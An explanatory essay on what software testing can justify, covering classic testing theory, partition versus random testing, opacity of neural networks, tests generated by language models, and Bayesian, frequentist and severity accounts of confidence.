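# Testing as a source of justified confidence, and whether it still works for opaque deep-learning systems

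## Tests, faults and learned systems

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. People test to find mistakes while they can still correct them, and to gain grounds for relying on the program afterwards. *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus that the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) uses to certify testers, lists both among the aims of testing.

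Most testing theory was developed for programs that people wrote by hand. Developers now build much of the software that people want to rely on by fitting it to large amounts of data, often without a complete account of what it should do. So far, standards bodies have continued to use the old testing methods. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a technical specification on testing AI systems, gives guidance on applying the existing international software-testing standards to them. Whether these methods justify the same confidence in learned systems is a harder question, and answering it requires defining some terms first.

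### What a test consists of

Suppose a program calculates income tax from a person's income and deductions. The law exempts the first 10,000 of income after deductions and taxes the rest at 20 per cent. A tester enters an income of 42,000 and deductions of 2,000, and the program returns 6,000. The tester works out the tax by hand, gets the same figure, and marks the test as passed.

A complete test consists of an input, an observed output and a verdict. The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis formalizes this in *Testing System Intelligence* (2023). A test case t goes into the system, a run r comes out, and a judge decides whether some property P(t, r) holds. Claiming that the system satisfies P means claiming that P(t, r) is true for every possible t, including those nobody tried.

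The tax program here is the **system under test**, the program, model or device whose behaviour the tester is checking. The **specification** describes what the system should do, in this case the exemption and the rate. The **checker**, which testing theorists call a test oracle, decides whether an output is right. It can be a person, a second program or another model. Checkers can make mistakes. For example, a tester who misremembers the exemption will fail correct outputs and may pass wrong ones.

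A **failure** is wrong behaviour on some input, and a **fault** is the defect that causes it. As ISTQB describes the sequence, a person makes an error, the error leaves a fault in the product, and the fault may in turn cause a failure. Often it does not. Some faults produce a failure every time the program executes them, some only in particular circumstances, and some never. (Failures can also come from outside the program, as when radiation corrupts a device's built-in software.)

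Suppose the programmer meant to write "if taxable income is at most 10,000, the tax is zero" but typed "equals 10,000" instead. The program correctly returns zero at 10,000 and 0.20 at 10,001. At 9,000, however, it takes 20 per cent of minus 1,000 and returns minus 200, when the tax should be zero. ISTQB uses a similar fault to show that tests at a limit and just above it can miss what a test just below it would find. A thousand tests on taxable incomes of 10,000 or more would all pass, even though the program is wrong for every taxable income below 10,000. A set of tests in which no failure appears is called a **clean run**.

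How much the fault matters depends on who uses the program. If one user in ten has a taxable income below 10,000, roughly one answer in ten is wrong. If the program serves only high earners, the fault may not cause a wrong answer for years. The **operational profile** describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. The same faulty code can be dependable under one profile and useless under another.

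Testers also differ in what they use to choose inputs. In **black-box testing** they work from the specification and see only the system's inputs and outputs. In **white-box testing** they also use the system's internal structure. A black-box tester might catch the faulty exemption by trying 9,000, while a white-box tester could see the equals sign in the code and know which inputs to try.

### Counting the inputs

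Testing every case would leave none unchecked, but even two inputs can have too many combinations to test. Suppose the tax program stores income and deductions as 64-bit numbers. Each can take 2^64 values, so there are 2^128 possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine running a billion tests a second would need about 10^22 years to test them all, several hundred billion times the age of the universe. A run of 1,000 tests covers about three parts in 10^36 of the pairs.

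Nobody earns most of those sums. If both numbers are whole amounts below ten million, only 10^14 pairs remain, and the same machine could run them all in little more than a day. But the checker would then have to judge 10^14 results. No person can do that, so the tester needs a second program that computes tax correctly, and that program needs testing too. Real tax returns also have many more than two entries, and ten entries in the same range give 10^70 combinations. ISTQB holds that exhaustive testing is infeasible except in trivial cases.

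The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic version of the argument in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). He considered a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. One multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, but trying all 2^54 pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years. In its lifetime, the circuit would therefore perform only a negligible fraction of the multiplications it was built for. Its users still needed every possible multiplication to be right, because they could not know in advance which ones they would ask for. Testing a sample gave little assurance, since it might miss whole classes of critical cases. This led Dijkstra to his often-repeated conclusion that program testing can show the presence of bugs, but never their absence.

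One failed test shows that something is wrong if the checker is sound, but passed tests don't show that nothing is wrong unless they cover every case.

In context, Dijkstra's line means that nobody can convincingly demonstrate a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box. This is a narrower claim than the dismissal of testing it is often taken to be. In a July 1970 report, *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, he asked, "On what can we base our confidence?" He answered that one studies the program's structure until one can see that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. Reasoning then covers the vast majority of cases, and tests need to cover only the few that remain. He thought that programs written with this in mind might need no tests at all.

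Dijkstra also explained why correctness is hard to achieve in large programs. If each of N components has probability p of being correct, he reckoned, the probability that the whole program is correct is something like p^N. A program with a hundred components, each 99 per cent likely to be correct, has only about a 37 per cent chance of being correct.

Passing tests can still provide some evidence of correctness without proving it. ISTQB repeats Dijkstra's principle and adds that testing lowers the probability that undiscovered defects remain. How much testing lowers that probability, and under what conditions, is a separate question from whether it can prove correctness.

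### How a neural network differs from written code

Dijkstra's remedy assumes that a system has a readable structure designed by a person, which is doubtful for a neural network.

Consider a network that takes a chest X-ray and returns a number between 0 and 1, which the hospital reads as how likely it is that the patient has pneumonia. The input is a long list of pixel brightnesses. These pass through successive layers of simple units, called neurons. In a common design, each neuron takes the values x₁, …, xₙ from the layer before it and computes

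a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the w's are numerical weights, b is a further number called the bias, and φ is a fixed non-linear function. The result a goes on to the next layer. A large network has millions or billions of such weights, and together they determine what it does with any image.

Developers set a neural network's weights by training it, rather than choosing them by hand. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with small random values, pass labelled examples through the network, and measure how far the outputs are from the labels. A training program then adjusts every weight and bias slightly to reduce that error. The cycle repeats over the whole set of examples, usually many times, until the outputs are good enough.

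People write code to fit the network, but the network itself has no line about pneumonia that someone could check. In the tax program, anyone who doubts the exemption can look at the line that contains the number 10,000.

The idea of a fault is broader for learned systems. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, that the defect may lie in the training data, the learning program or the software library underneath it. If a clerk swapped the labels on one hospital's training images, the network would misread X-rays even if all the code were correct.

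The specification is a bigger problem. Nobody can define, in terms of pixel brightness, which images show pneumonia; if anyone could, there would be little reason to train a network. Developers instead use labelled examples and a target, such as a minimum share of correct answers. They then typically check the network's answers against a radiologist's labels, though ISTQB warns that experts disagree and make mistakes. A failed test also proves less than it did for Dijkstra, because a single misread X-ray may be one of the errors that the target allowed for, whereas a single wrong tax bill proves that the calculator has a fault.

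Anyone with a neural network's file can read every weight and repeat the arithmetic. Sifakis nonetheless judged in 2023 that only black-box testing could be applied to neural networks, because their size and non-linearity prevented anyone from turning that arithmetic into a usable model of their behaviour. Philosophers call this condition opacity. Testers do have some internal measures, such as neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests activates above some threshold. These measures can reveal parts of the network that the tests never exercised. ISTQB cautions that high coverage does not guarantee good behaviour on new inputs, because a network can reach the right answer for the wrong reasons.

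### Training data and test data

A network's score on the images used to fit it is almost worthless as evidence of how it will perform on new ones. With enough weights, a network can learn to match the labels of almost any collection, even one with no pattern to learn. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan give the extreme case of a deep network trained on pure noise, which fits its training sample very well and then fails on new data. Milder versions of this problem are called overfitting.

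Developers therefore divide their labelled examples. They fit the weights to the **training data** and set aside the **test data**, also called held-out data, until the network is finished. They usually also keep a separate validation set for comparing versions and adjusting settings during development.

The reason for the separation is statistical. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, let h(x) be the network's answer on input x and c(x) the true one. The quantity of interest is the probability that the two agree on a future case:

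E = Pr[h(x) = c(x)]

A tester can observe the share of m test cases on which they agree, but not E itself. If those cases are a random sample from the same source as the future ones and played no part in choosing the network, the observed share is an unbiased estimate of E, and with a large sample it will probably be close to E. That probability applies before anyone draws the sample, and the sample actually drawn can still be unrepresentative.

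Both conditions are easy to break. A developer who checks the test score, changes the network and checks again has begun to use the test data to choose the network, and the score gradually rises without a matching improvement on new patients. Grote and colleagues observe that, strictly, developers can use a test set only once. Setting aside more images for testing also leaves fewer for training.

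The requirement of a common source causes a different problem. Grote and colleagues mention networks that classified disease from annotations in the margins of medical images. If one hospital's staff mark the films of their sickest patients, a network that relies on the marks will do well on both the training images and held-out images from that hospital, because both sets carry the marks. Its accuracy may collapse at a hospital where staff do not mark films this way. Holding data out guards against a network that has merely fitted its examples, but not against one that relies on a peculiarity shared by the training and test images.

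### Two clean runs

Now put the two systems side by side. A programmer has written the tax calculator by hand, and an accountant has checked its answers on 1,000 pairs of income and deductions. All 1,000 were right. The X-ray network has classified 1,000 held-out images, and its answer matched the radiologists' label on every one. (Real networks seldom manage a perfect score on a task like this. The example supposes one so that the two records are the same.)

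Sifakis would expect the records to differ in strength as evidence. In a comparison of systems, he says that tests of a flight controller, for which engineers have a mathematical model, give conclusive evidence. For an image classifier he writes "statistical evidence" followed by a question mark, because there is no settled method for choosing the images. A tax calculator whose code an expert can read looks more like the flight controller.

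But reading the code provides evidence beyond the 1,000 passes. A customer who receives only the test report knows just that each product was tried 1,000 times and never failed. The calculator with the mistyped exemption could have passed the same tests if the accountant never tried a taxable income under 10,000. If someone drew the X-rays at random from the hospital's own patients, they may even resemble real use more closely than the accountant's choice of sums. Do the two results deserve the same confidence?

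## Finding failures and gaining confidence

The answer depends partly on how the testers chose their 1,000 cases. Suppose the accountant tried to break the calculator with awkward returns, such as blank forms, deductions larger than the income, and incomes one penny above the exemption. The hospital's X-rays came from its ordinary patients. The accountant's clean run is evidence that certain likely mistakes are absent, but it doesn't show how often the calculator will go wrong for its customers, since few of them will file such returns. The hospital's clean run is evidence about how often the network will go wrong there, although perhaps none of the 1,000 patients had the rare condition that would make it fail.

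The abstract of a research project listed on Grantome, a database of grants, expresses the two aims of testing as probabilities. The first is the probability that a testing method will uncover a failure in a program, and the second is the probability that the program cannot fail once the method has found nothing. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, use the term **debug testing** for probing a program for defects so that someone can remove them. In **operational testing**, the tester feeds the program the mix of inputs it will meet in use and waits for failures.

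### From proof to probability

Some early theorists hoped for tests that would leave no doubt. In *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart (1975) proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors, which seems to contradict Dijkstra. Their proof concerns test criteria, the rules for deciding which sets of tests are thorough. Zhu, Hall and May explain in their survey of such rules, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, that a criterion needs two properties. It is reliable if a program that passes one set of tests meeting the criterion would pass every such set. It is valid if some set meeting the criterion would expose an error whenever the program contains one.

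To prove the theorem, suppose a program passes one set of tests that meets a reliable and valid criterion. Because the criterion is reliable, the program would also pass every other set that meets it. If the program contained an error, at least one of these sets would expose it, because the criterion is valid. The program therefore contains no error.

The calculator with the mistyped exemption is wrong for every taxable income below 10,000. The criterion "any three taxable incomes of 10,000 or more" is reliable, because the program always passes, but it isn't valid. "Any three taxable incomes" is valid but unreliable, because the result depends on which three the tester picks. "At least one taxable income on each side of the exemption" is both reliable and valid for this program, but we can see this only because we already know the fault. If the mistake had instead affected only a taxable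 income of exactly 50,000, tests that meet the same criterion could miss it.

Goodenough and Gerhart recognised that their theorem is useful only to someone who can show that a test is reliable, and they gave examples of why running every statement or every path in a program is usually not enough. According to Zhu and colleagues, William Howden's work soon afterwards established that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid. Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, found that for any given program, a criterion always has at least one of these properties. If none of the permitted test sets exposes an error, the program passes them all and the criterion is reliable. If one of them does, the criterion is valid.

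Weyuker and Ostrand set the more limited goal of ruling out particular faults. They called a class of inputs revealing if the program handles all of them correctly or fails on all of them, a property later writers call homogeneity. A tester who suspects a particular fault looks for a class in which that fault would make every output wrong, then tests one input from it. A pass rules out the suspected fault but not others.

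Glenford Myers had already defined testing as running a program with the intent of finding errors. In *The Psychology of Testing*, part of his 1979 textbook *The Art of Software Testing* (third edition, Myers 2012), he considers several other definitions upside-down, including the view that testing establishes confidence that a program does what it should. He argues that a test should add value, and that it does so when someone finds an error and removes it. He therefore counts a test as successful when it makes the program fail.

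That leaves little role for a test run that finds no failures. Hamlet (1985) set out to give it one in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, and published the theory in a journal in 1987. He treated a test at release purely as assessment. At best it finds no failures, and its purpose is to justify the decision to stop testing. He thought methods built for debugging couldn't do this, because a hostile programmer who knew which methods the testers would use could adjust an incorrect program to pass them all without correcting it.

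Hamlet gave up certainty and treated each run of the program as a draw from a pool of possible runs, some of which may be failures. The more draws he makes without a failure, the smaller the share of failures in the pool could plausibly be. He took the calculation from Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning, which relates the number of draws to the chance of having missed a kind of object.

He insisted on a distinction between "probably correct" and "unlikely to fail in use". The mistyped calculator is certainly incorrect, but it is unlikely to fail if it serves only high earners. He argued that a theory of correctness needs no operational profile, which testers often don't know. He also doubted that typical inputs sample the code fairly, since the rest of the program has already shaped the values that reach a deeply buried routine. He compared this to drawing balls from an urn to learn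 their colour. If the urn holds polished brass and steel balls and they are drawn with a magnet, every ball drawn will be silver.

### Random tests against chosen ones

Testers usually divide the possible inputs into classes whose members should behave alike and try one or a few from each, rather than drawing inputs at random. This is called partition testing. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared it with random sampling and found much less difference than testers expected. Testers had expected partition testing to be clearly better because random sampling ignores everything the tester knows.

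Let θ be the program's failure rate, the probability that it fails on an input drawn from the operational profile. The probability that n random tests reveal at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

In partition testing, the tester takes nᵢ inputs from class i, which has its own failure rate θᵢ. The probability of finding a failure is then

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θ_K)^n_K

For a fair comparison, the total number of tests must be the same.

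Hamlet and Taylor began with K classes, each equally likely to receive a random input, and one test per class. Partition testing has its largest advantage over random testing when all the failures lie in one class, which then fails at the rate Kθ, where θ is the overall failure rate. With 50 classes and an overall failure rate of 1 in 100, partition testing finds a failure half the time and 50 random tests find one about 39 per cent of the time. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the figures are 5 per cent and 4.9 per cent. Even in the limiting case most favourable to partition testing, random testing is 63 per cent as likely to find a failure.

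Hamlet and Taylor then took up a more realistic model, published by Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos in 1984, in which random inputs land in some classes more often than others. Each class has a 2 per cent chance of having a failure rate above 98 per cent, and otherwise its failure rate is below 4.9 per cent. They varied these proportions and limits, the number of classes and the number of tests in each. Partition testing was always more effective, but they rated random testing at least 80 per cent as effective in every variation. In the original case, 32 random tests did as well as one test in each of 25 classes.

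The 80 per cent figure somewhat overstates how well random testing compares with partition testing. It seems to be an average of the ratios from separate simulated programs, and in most of those no class was bad, so the two methods performed almost equally well. In the variation with the most uniform classes, the average probability of finding a failure was 0.49 for partition testing and 0.34 for random testing. Dividing the second by the first gives 69 per cent, whereas the paper reports 85. The general finding still holds, because a tester could make up the difference by running more random tests.

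The comparison changes when failures occur in places that random tests rarely reach. Hamlet and Taylor modelled this with what they called hidden classes. Their results are consistent with a program that has 25 classes, 20 of them hidden, and fails once in 100,000 uses overall. The probabilities of finding at least one failure are as follows:

| Failure rate inside the hidden classes | One test in each of 25 classes | 25 random tests |
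|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.88 | 0.00025 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.00025 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| None | 0.00005 | 0.00025 |

When the hidden classes fail one time in ten, partition testing is about 3,500 times as likely as random testing to find a failure. When they never fail, it wastes most of its tests on them and does a fifth as well as random testing. In a related experiment with 24 hidden classes and a low overall failure rate, partition testing was clearly better if each hidden class had at least a 1 in 100 chance of failing on every input, but random testing was significantly better when that chance fell to 1 in 1,000.

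Making the classes less uniform cut the effectiveness of partition testing by at most 22 per cent, less than one would expect from the theory of revealing classes. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing's advantage comes from testing more heavily where failures are likely, so dividing up the inputs helps only if one has some idea where to look. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on routines such as those written by the least experienced programmer or redesigned late in the project.

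Hamlet and Taylor also revisited Hamlet's theory of probable correctness and corrected its formula. Under the corrected formula, a series of tests without a failure gives a stated level of confidence that less than a stated share of possible runs would fail. This is weaker than the theory's name suggests, because a small share is still not zero. Partition testing did badly under this model because each class has to meet a stricter standard than the whole program. To keep the probability of a hidden failure below 1 in 1,000 across 20 classes, a tester must keep it below about 1 in 20,000 in each. Hamlet and Taylor trusted this model less than the other, partly because nobody knows how to draw independent samples of a program's internal behaviour by choosing its inputs.

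### Why provoked failures are a poor guide to daily use

A tester looking for failures should use unusual inputs, so the results don't show how often the system fails on ordinary ones. If a tax calculator gets three of ten awkward returns wrong, it may still be right for nearly everyone. Even one that gets all ten right may mishandle some common kind of return that nobody found suspicious.

Tests become even weaker evidence once programmers have fixed every fault they exposed. The same tests will then pass, but Hamlet and Taylor see no reason to give that pass any further significance. They especially distrust a release test assembled from old debugging tests. They calculate that 99 per cent confidence that a program fails less than once in a million uses requires about 4.6 million runs without a failure, on inputs drawn from the operational profile. A partition test with one input in each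 of 100 classes supports high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25, however cleverly the tester chose the classes.

Finding more failures doesn't guarantee a better program. Frankl and colleagues describe a program with six separate groups of failing inputs. The largest group causes a failure in 1 use in 100, and each of the other five in 1 use in 1,000, so the program fails 15 times in 1,000 uses. Its developers want no more than 10 failures in 1,000 uses. They can run six tests, and they perfectly repair whatever they find. A debug tester with good intuition aims one test at each group, with a 50 per cent chance of hitting each small one and a 1 per cent chance of hitting the large one. She finds at least one failure 97 per cent of the time but meets the target only 4 per cent of the time, because she has to find either the large group or all five small ones. An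 operational tester finds at least one failure only 9 per cent of the time but meets the target 6 per cent of the time.

Frankl and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, and it can be changed to favor debug testing. A debug tester who was certain to hit every small group would always meet the target, but she would need other evidence to know that she had. They conclude that debug testing may sometimes produce the more reliable program but cannot demonstrate the reliability achieved.

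Operational testing is also not enough where a single failure could be a disaster. In the hidden-class example, classes that fail one time in ten can receive at most one input in 10,000, because otherwise the program's overall failure rate would be higher. Users might not reach them for years. If one of those inputs could kill somebody, testers can't rely on a random sample to find it, and Hamlet and Taylor accept that only a deliberate search is adequate.

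### What a release test is for

Weyuker (1986) writes in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* that one of the most important problems in software engineering is how to tell whether a program has been tested enough to release with reasonable confidence. The decision to release provides the strongest case for treating confidence as an aim of testing. When a test finds a serious failure, the program normally goes back for repair, so the last test before a release is one that found nothing serious. If tests were valuable only for the failures they found, that last test would have been a waste of time. The chance that it might have found a failure explains why the developers ran it, but not why they are justified in releasing the program afterwards.

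The University of Auckland's *Myers' testing principles* (2015) raises a similar doubt about Myers's rule against planning a test in the expectation of finding no errors. It argues that nobody should present a product for its final acceptance test without being strongly confident that it will pass. *Confidence*, a University of Washington course slide, accepts Dijkstra's remark about bugs as accurate but calls it "largely immaterial", because the objective is to build confidence, not to provide proof.

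Myers worried mainly that people who want to show that a program works will drift towards tests that it is likely to pass. The computer scientist Alex Groce reaches a similar position from the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that no number of observations can establish a universal theory and that science advances by trying to refute its theories. Groce argues that no number of correct runs should convince us that a program does what it is supposed to do, and that good testers try hard to show that it doesn't.

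Testers who hope a program works can bias a test, both when they choose the inputs and when they judge the outputs. Both problems can be remedied without changing the aim of testing. Drawing inputs at random from the operational profile keeps testers from choosing them. Writing down the correct output before running the program, as Myers himself advises, makes testers less likely to accept a plausible wrong one.

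Popper's deeper objection is harder to answer, because he rejected even the idea that evidence makes a theory probable. Few hospitals could work on that basis, since someone has to decide whether to switch the X-ray network on. It would be strange to have no more confidence in a network that had handled a million ordinary cases correctly than in one that had never run. Groce prefers tests with a high potential to prove the program wrong, a quality philosophers call severity. If severity matters, then passing a severe test should justify more confidence than passing an easy one, which implies that confidence comes in degrees.

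Cem Kaner, a software engineering professor and lawyer, defines testing in *Software Testing as a Social Science* (2004) as a technical investigation done to expose quality-related information about a product. He lists purposes for this information, from finding defects and assessing quality to reducing the risk of lawsuits, and points out that different purposes need different tests. Kaner would have testers report what they find rather than provide confidence, and leave someone else to weigh the costs and decide what to do.

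This is a sensible division of labour, but the manager who decides whether to ship still needs to know how far the report supports relying on the product, and the tester has to choose tests that bear on that. Kaner himself advises newcomers to push a program harder and harder until their best ideas stop finding problems, and then to stop testing and ship it. Hamlet and Taylor warn against inferring that a program is ready because such testing no longer finds problems. That result may reflect the limits of the tester's ideas and be poor evidence of how the program will behave for its users.

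Hamlet and Taylor use "confidence" both for an ordinary belief that a program is good and for a statistical quantity, the probability attached to a claim about its failure rate. In their figures, a developer may feel thoroughly reassured by one clean test in each of 100 carefully chosen classes, when the evidence supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 25. Because the feeling can be wrong by that much, a release test should measure how well the evidence supports a claim about the failure rate.

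### Tests that nobody reads

Developers can now get that feeling of confidence with little effort by using language models. A developer asks a model to write tests for a program, the tests all pass, and nobody reads them. The programmer Mark Seemann argued on blog.ploeh.dk in January 2026 that such tests are mere ceremony.

His reasoning starts from the fact that automated tests are programs, so they may have faults too. In an October 2025 post on blog.ploeh.dk, Seemann explained how test-driven development deals with this. The programmer writes a test for a feature that doesn't exist yet and predicts that it will fail. If it passes, the test is faulty and may, for instance, be comparing a value with itself. If it fails as predicted, the programmer has some evidence that it can detect the missing feature. The programmer then writes the feature and checks that the test passes.

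When a language model writes tests for code that already exists, every test passes on its first run, so nobody sees any of them fail. Seemann imagines a model that writes machine code the developer can't read, along with a second program that supposedly tests the first. He asks how the developer would know that the second program ran any tests at all. He thinks someone who never looks at generated code is already in this position.

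He allows that simple, repetitive applications may well work if the code looks reasonable and a few quick trials succeed. He also suggests temporarily breaking the program to see whether the tests fail, watching each test fail before letting the model write the feature, or having people write the tests and leaving the program to the model.

The suggestion about sabotage weakens his conclusion. A test is valuable because it would fail if the program were wrong, regardless of who wrote the test or whether anyone read it. Groce describes how testers can make small random changes to a program and see whether the tests detect them. A machine can do this thousands of times without anyone reading a line. If the generated tests catch most of the changes, they are useful. People have never been able to read everything in large-scale testing anyway. Hamlet asked in 1985 who would examine a million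 results, and his answer was a specification precise enough for a machine to apply, or a second program written independently to compare with the first.

Those remedies depend on having the right answers from somewhere other than the program under test. Suppose a language model reads the mistyped tax calculator and writes a test stating that a taxable income of 9,000 should produce a tax of minus 200. The test passes, and it will fail whenever someone changes that line of code, even to correct it. Sabotaging the code will not expose the mistake, because the test accurately records what the program does. To find it, someone has to compare the expected answer with the tax law.

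## What makes confidence justified

**Justified confidence** is a degree of belief that the evidence supports, regardless of how strong the feeling of confidence is. It can still be mistaken, because a program that passed an excellent set of tests may fail later. Unjustified confidence can also turn out to be right, as when a program whose tests nobody read happens to be correct.

Whether confidence is justified also depends on what the belief is about. Hamlet distinguished "probably correct" from "unlikely to fail in use", and the two claims need different evidence.

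### Rare failures and no faults

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, describe two camps among people who assess critical software. One uses operational testing to estimate a program's failure rate, and the other uses inspections, proofs and systematic tests to build confidence that the program has no faults. Bertolino and Strigini report that, in their experience, people who build or approve life-critical software mostly think the second way. These people see an extra check as raising the chance that no dangerous fault remains, not as lowering a failure rate.

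Both beliefs bear on whether the program will get through its working life without failing. Let p be the probability that it has no faults, and θ its failure rate if it has some. The probability of T uses in a row without a failure is then

p + (1 − p) × (1 − θ)^T

As T grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but p does not change. A low failure rate is enough for a short working life. A nuclear plant's protection system that has to act twice a year for 30 years faces 60 demands. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it has a 94 per cent chance of meeting them all. A type of airliner with 400 aircraft, each flying 300 times a year for 30 years, makes 3.6 million flights. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10 million flights leaves only a 70 per cent chance that its software never fails. Showing that the software was 90 per cent likely to be free of dangerous faults would give better assurance,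 without any estimate of a failure rate.

Such claims are hard to show to be true. Bertolino and Strigini find them plausible for a few very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, and for particular kinds of failure that a formal proof rules out. Even in these cases, hardly anyone collects statistics on how often similar programs or proofs later turned out to be faulty. Povyakalo and Strigini add that there is no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of good development practices will bring the failure rate below a given level.

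A high probability of perfection also doesn't limit how bad the program could be if it isn't perfect. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and one realistic test would have revealed it.

The target for the X-ray network allows for some errors, so the hospital needs a claim about the network's failure rate. There are at least four accounts of what would justify the hospital's confidence in such a claim.

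### Degrees of belief

Suppose the hospital picked 1,000 X-rays at random from those of all its patients, and the network read every one correctly. The hospital wants to claim that the network misreads fewer than 3 in 1,000 of its patients' X-rays. A network that misread exactly 3 in 1,000 would have about a 5 per cent chance of reading all 1,000 correctly.

On the Bayesian account, confidence in a claim is the probability that a person gives it after taking the evidence into account. She starts with a prior, her degree of belief before the test, and revises it by Bayes's theorem:

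odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The **likelihood ratio** is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival claim is true. Suppose the hospital's physicist thinks the network is either good, misreading 1 X-ray in 10,000, or bad, misreading 3 in 1,000. A good network has a 90 per cent chance of a clean run and a bad one about 5 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is about 18. If she thought the two equally likely beforehand, she should now be 95 per cent sure that the network is good. If she had thought it had only a 1 in 20 chance of being good, she should now be 49 per cent sure.

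The usual objection is that nobody knows what the prior should be. Analysts without real prior information often use a default one. Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, argue that the resulting probability is then nobody's degree of belief. They also cite a theorem that there are always some false claims that such a calculation tends to give a high probability.

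A track record gives a better prior. Bertolino and Strigini would ask how many similar programs the same company has produced and how many seem to have been free of defects, though they concede there are usually too few to judge by. Without a record, the physicist can still report the likelihood ratio and let her readers apply it to their own priors.

Her 95 per cent also depends on which alternatives she considered. If she adds the hypothesis that the network is middling and misreads 1 in 1,000, and gives all three hypotheses equal priors, the probability that the network is good drops to 68 per cent. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) calls it a fallacy to count data as good evidence for a claim just because one particular rival fits the data much worse. Seeing one white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it is poor evidence that 90 per cent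 of swans are white. Bayesians can avoid the fallacy by spreading the prior over every possible failure rate. Mayo accepts that her criticism applies to tests that compare two hypotheses, not to Bayesian inference in general.

### Confidence levels

When statisticians report 95 per cent confidence, they are usually describing the procedure they used to turn data into a claim. In the definition Cella and Martin use, a procedure has a **confidence level** of 95 per cent if its chance of producing a claim that excludes the true value is at most 5 per cent, whatever that value is.

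The hospital might certify that the network misreads fewer than 3 in 1,000 images if and only if the network reads 1,000 test images without error. If the true error rate is 3 in 1,000 or higher, the network has at most a 5 per cent chance of being certified. The error-free run therefore supports the claim at the 95 per cent level.

This doesn't mean the claim is 95 per cent likely to be true. Suppose a supplier's networks all misread exactly 3 in 1,000. If it submits 1,000 networks, about 50 will have a clean run and be certified, and all of those certificates will be false. The rule has still met its 95 per cent confidence level, because it certified only about 5 per cent of the bad networks.

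Bertolino and Strigini consider classical confidence levels inadequate for deciding whether to accept a program, because the levels ignore how often programs are faulty in the first place. The reply is that this is also a strength, since the guarantee needs no prior and holds whatever the supplier sends. A regulator who applies the rule for years can count on certifying few of the bad networks submitted. But to know how many of the certified networks are bad, the regulator also needs to know what share of the submissions were bad, which is a prior.

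### Severity

Mayo wants a standard that applies to the particular claim, not only to the long run of cases. On her account, a claim has passed a severe test if it agrees with the data and, with high probability, would not have passed so well if it were false. That probability is the **severity** of the test. It measures how thoroughly the test has probed the claim for error, and Mayo explicitly says that it does not measure how probable the claim is.

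One clean run tests some claims more severely than others. If the network misread 3 in 1,000, the hospital would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, so the claim "fewer than 3 in 1,000" passes with a severity of 95 per cent. The claim "fewer than 1 in 1,000" passes with a severity of only 63 per cent, and "fewer than 1 in 10,000" with about 10 per cent. The claim that the network never misreads anything has hardly been tested, because a network with a tiny failure rate would almost certainly have passed.

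The idea comes from Popper, who called a theory corroborated if it had survived serious attempts to refute it. In the chapter *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018), Mayo explains that his account needs tests that would probably have exposed a false theory, but that he could not call any test reliable in this way without the inductive reasoning he rejected. He admitted that corroboration is only a report on past performance and offers little about the future. Mayo accepts induction and uses statistics, which Popper once told her he regretted not having studied, to work out how probable it was that a test would find an error.

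Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2023) object in *A Bayesian perspective on severity* that Mayo's severity neglects the context of the research. They focus on one of her examples, in which a hundred measurements of a body of water average 152 degrees Fahrenheit and the question is whether the true mean exceeds 150. The claim that it does passes with a severity of about 98 per cent, but the claim that it exceeds 153 passes with only 16 per cent. They point out that the severity of the second claim would be the same if the water's normal temperature were 100 degrees, even though an average of 152 would then be far more alarming.

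Mayo replies that the normal temperature has no bearing on whether the mean exceeds 153. If the mean were exactly 153, 84 per cent of samples would average more than 152, so anyone who inferred "above 153" from an average of 152 would usually be wrong. If 100 were normal, she would first suspect that the thermometer was broken.

Her reply succeeds for the water, but severity leaves out background knowledge that matters to a buyer. Each of the supplier's 50 false certificates is based on a test with a severity of 95 per cent. Mayo can answer that she never offered severity as a probability of truth, but a hospital deciding whether to switch the network on will still want that probability.

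Deciding how much severity to demand raises a technical problem. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* proves that severity does not converge as the sample grows unless the required threshold depends on the sample size.

### Eliminated doubts

Engineers who must persuade a regulator that a system is safe often write an **assurance case**, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim about the system. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, compare it to a court case, where lawyers present evidence and argue that it supports a verdict. An assurance case has a top-level claim, such as "the system is safe". Narrower claims support it, for example that the engineers have eliminated hazard A and that they have eliminated hazard B, and evidence such as test results supports each narrower claim.

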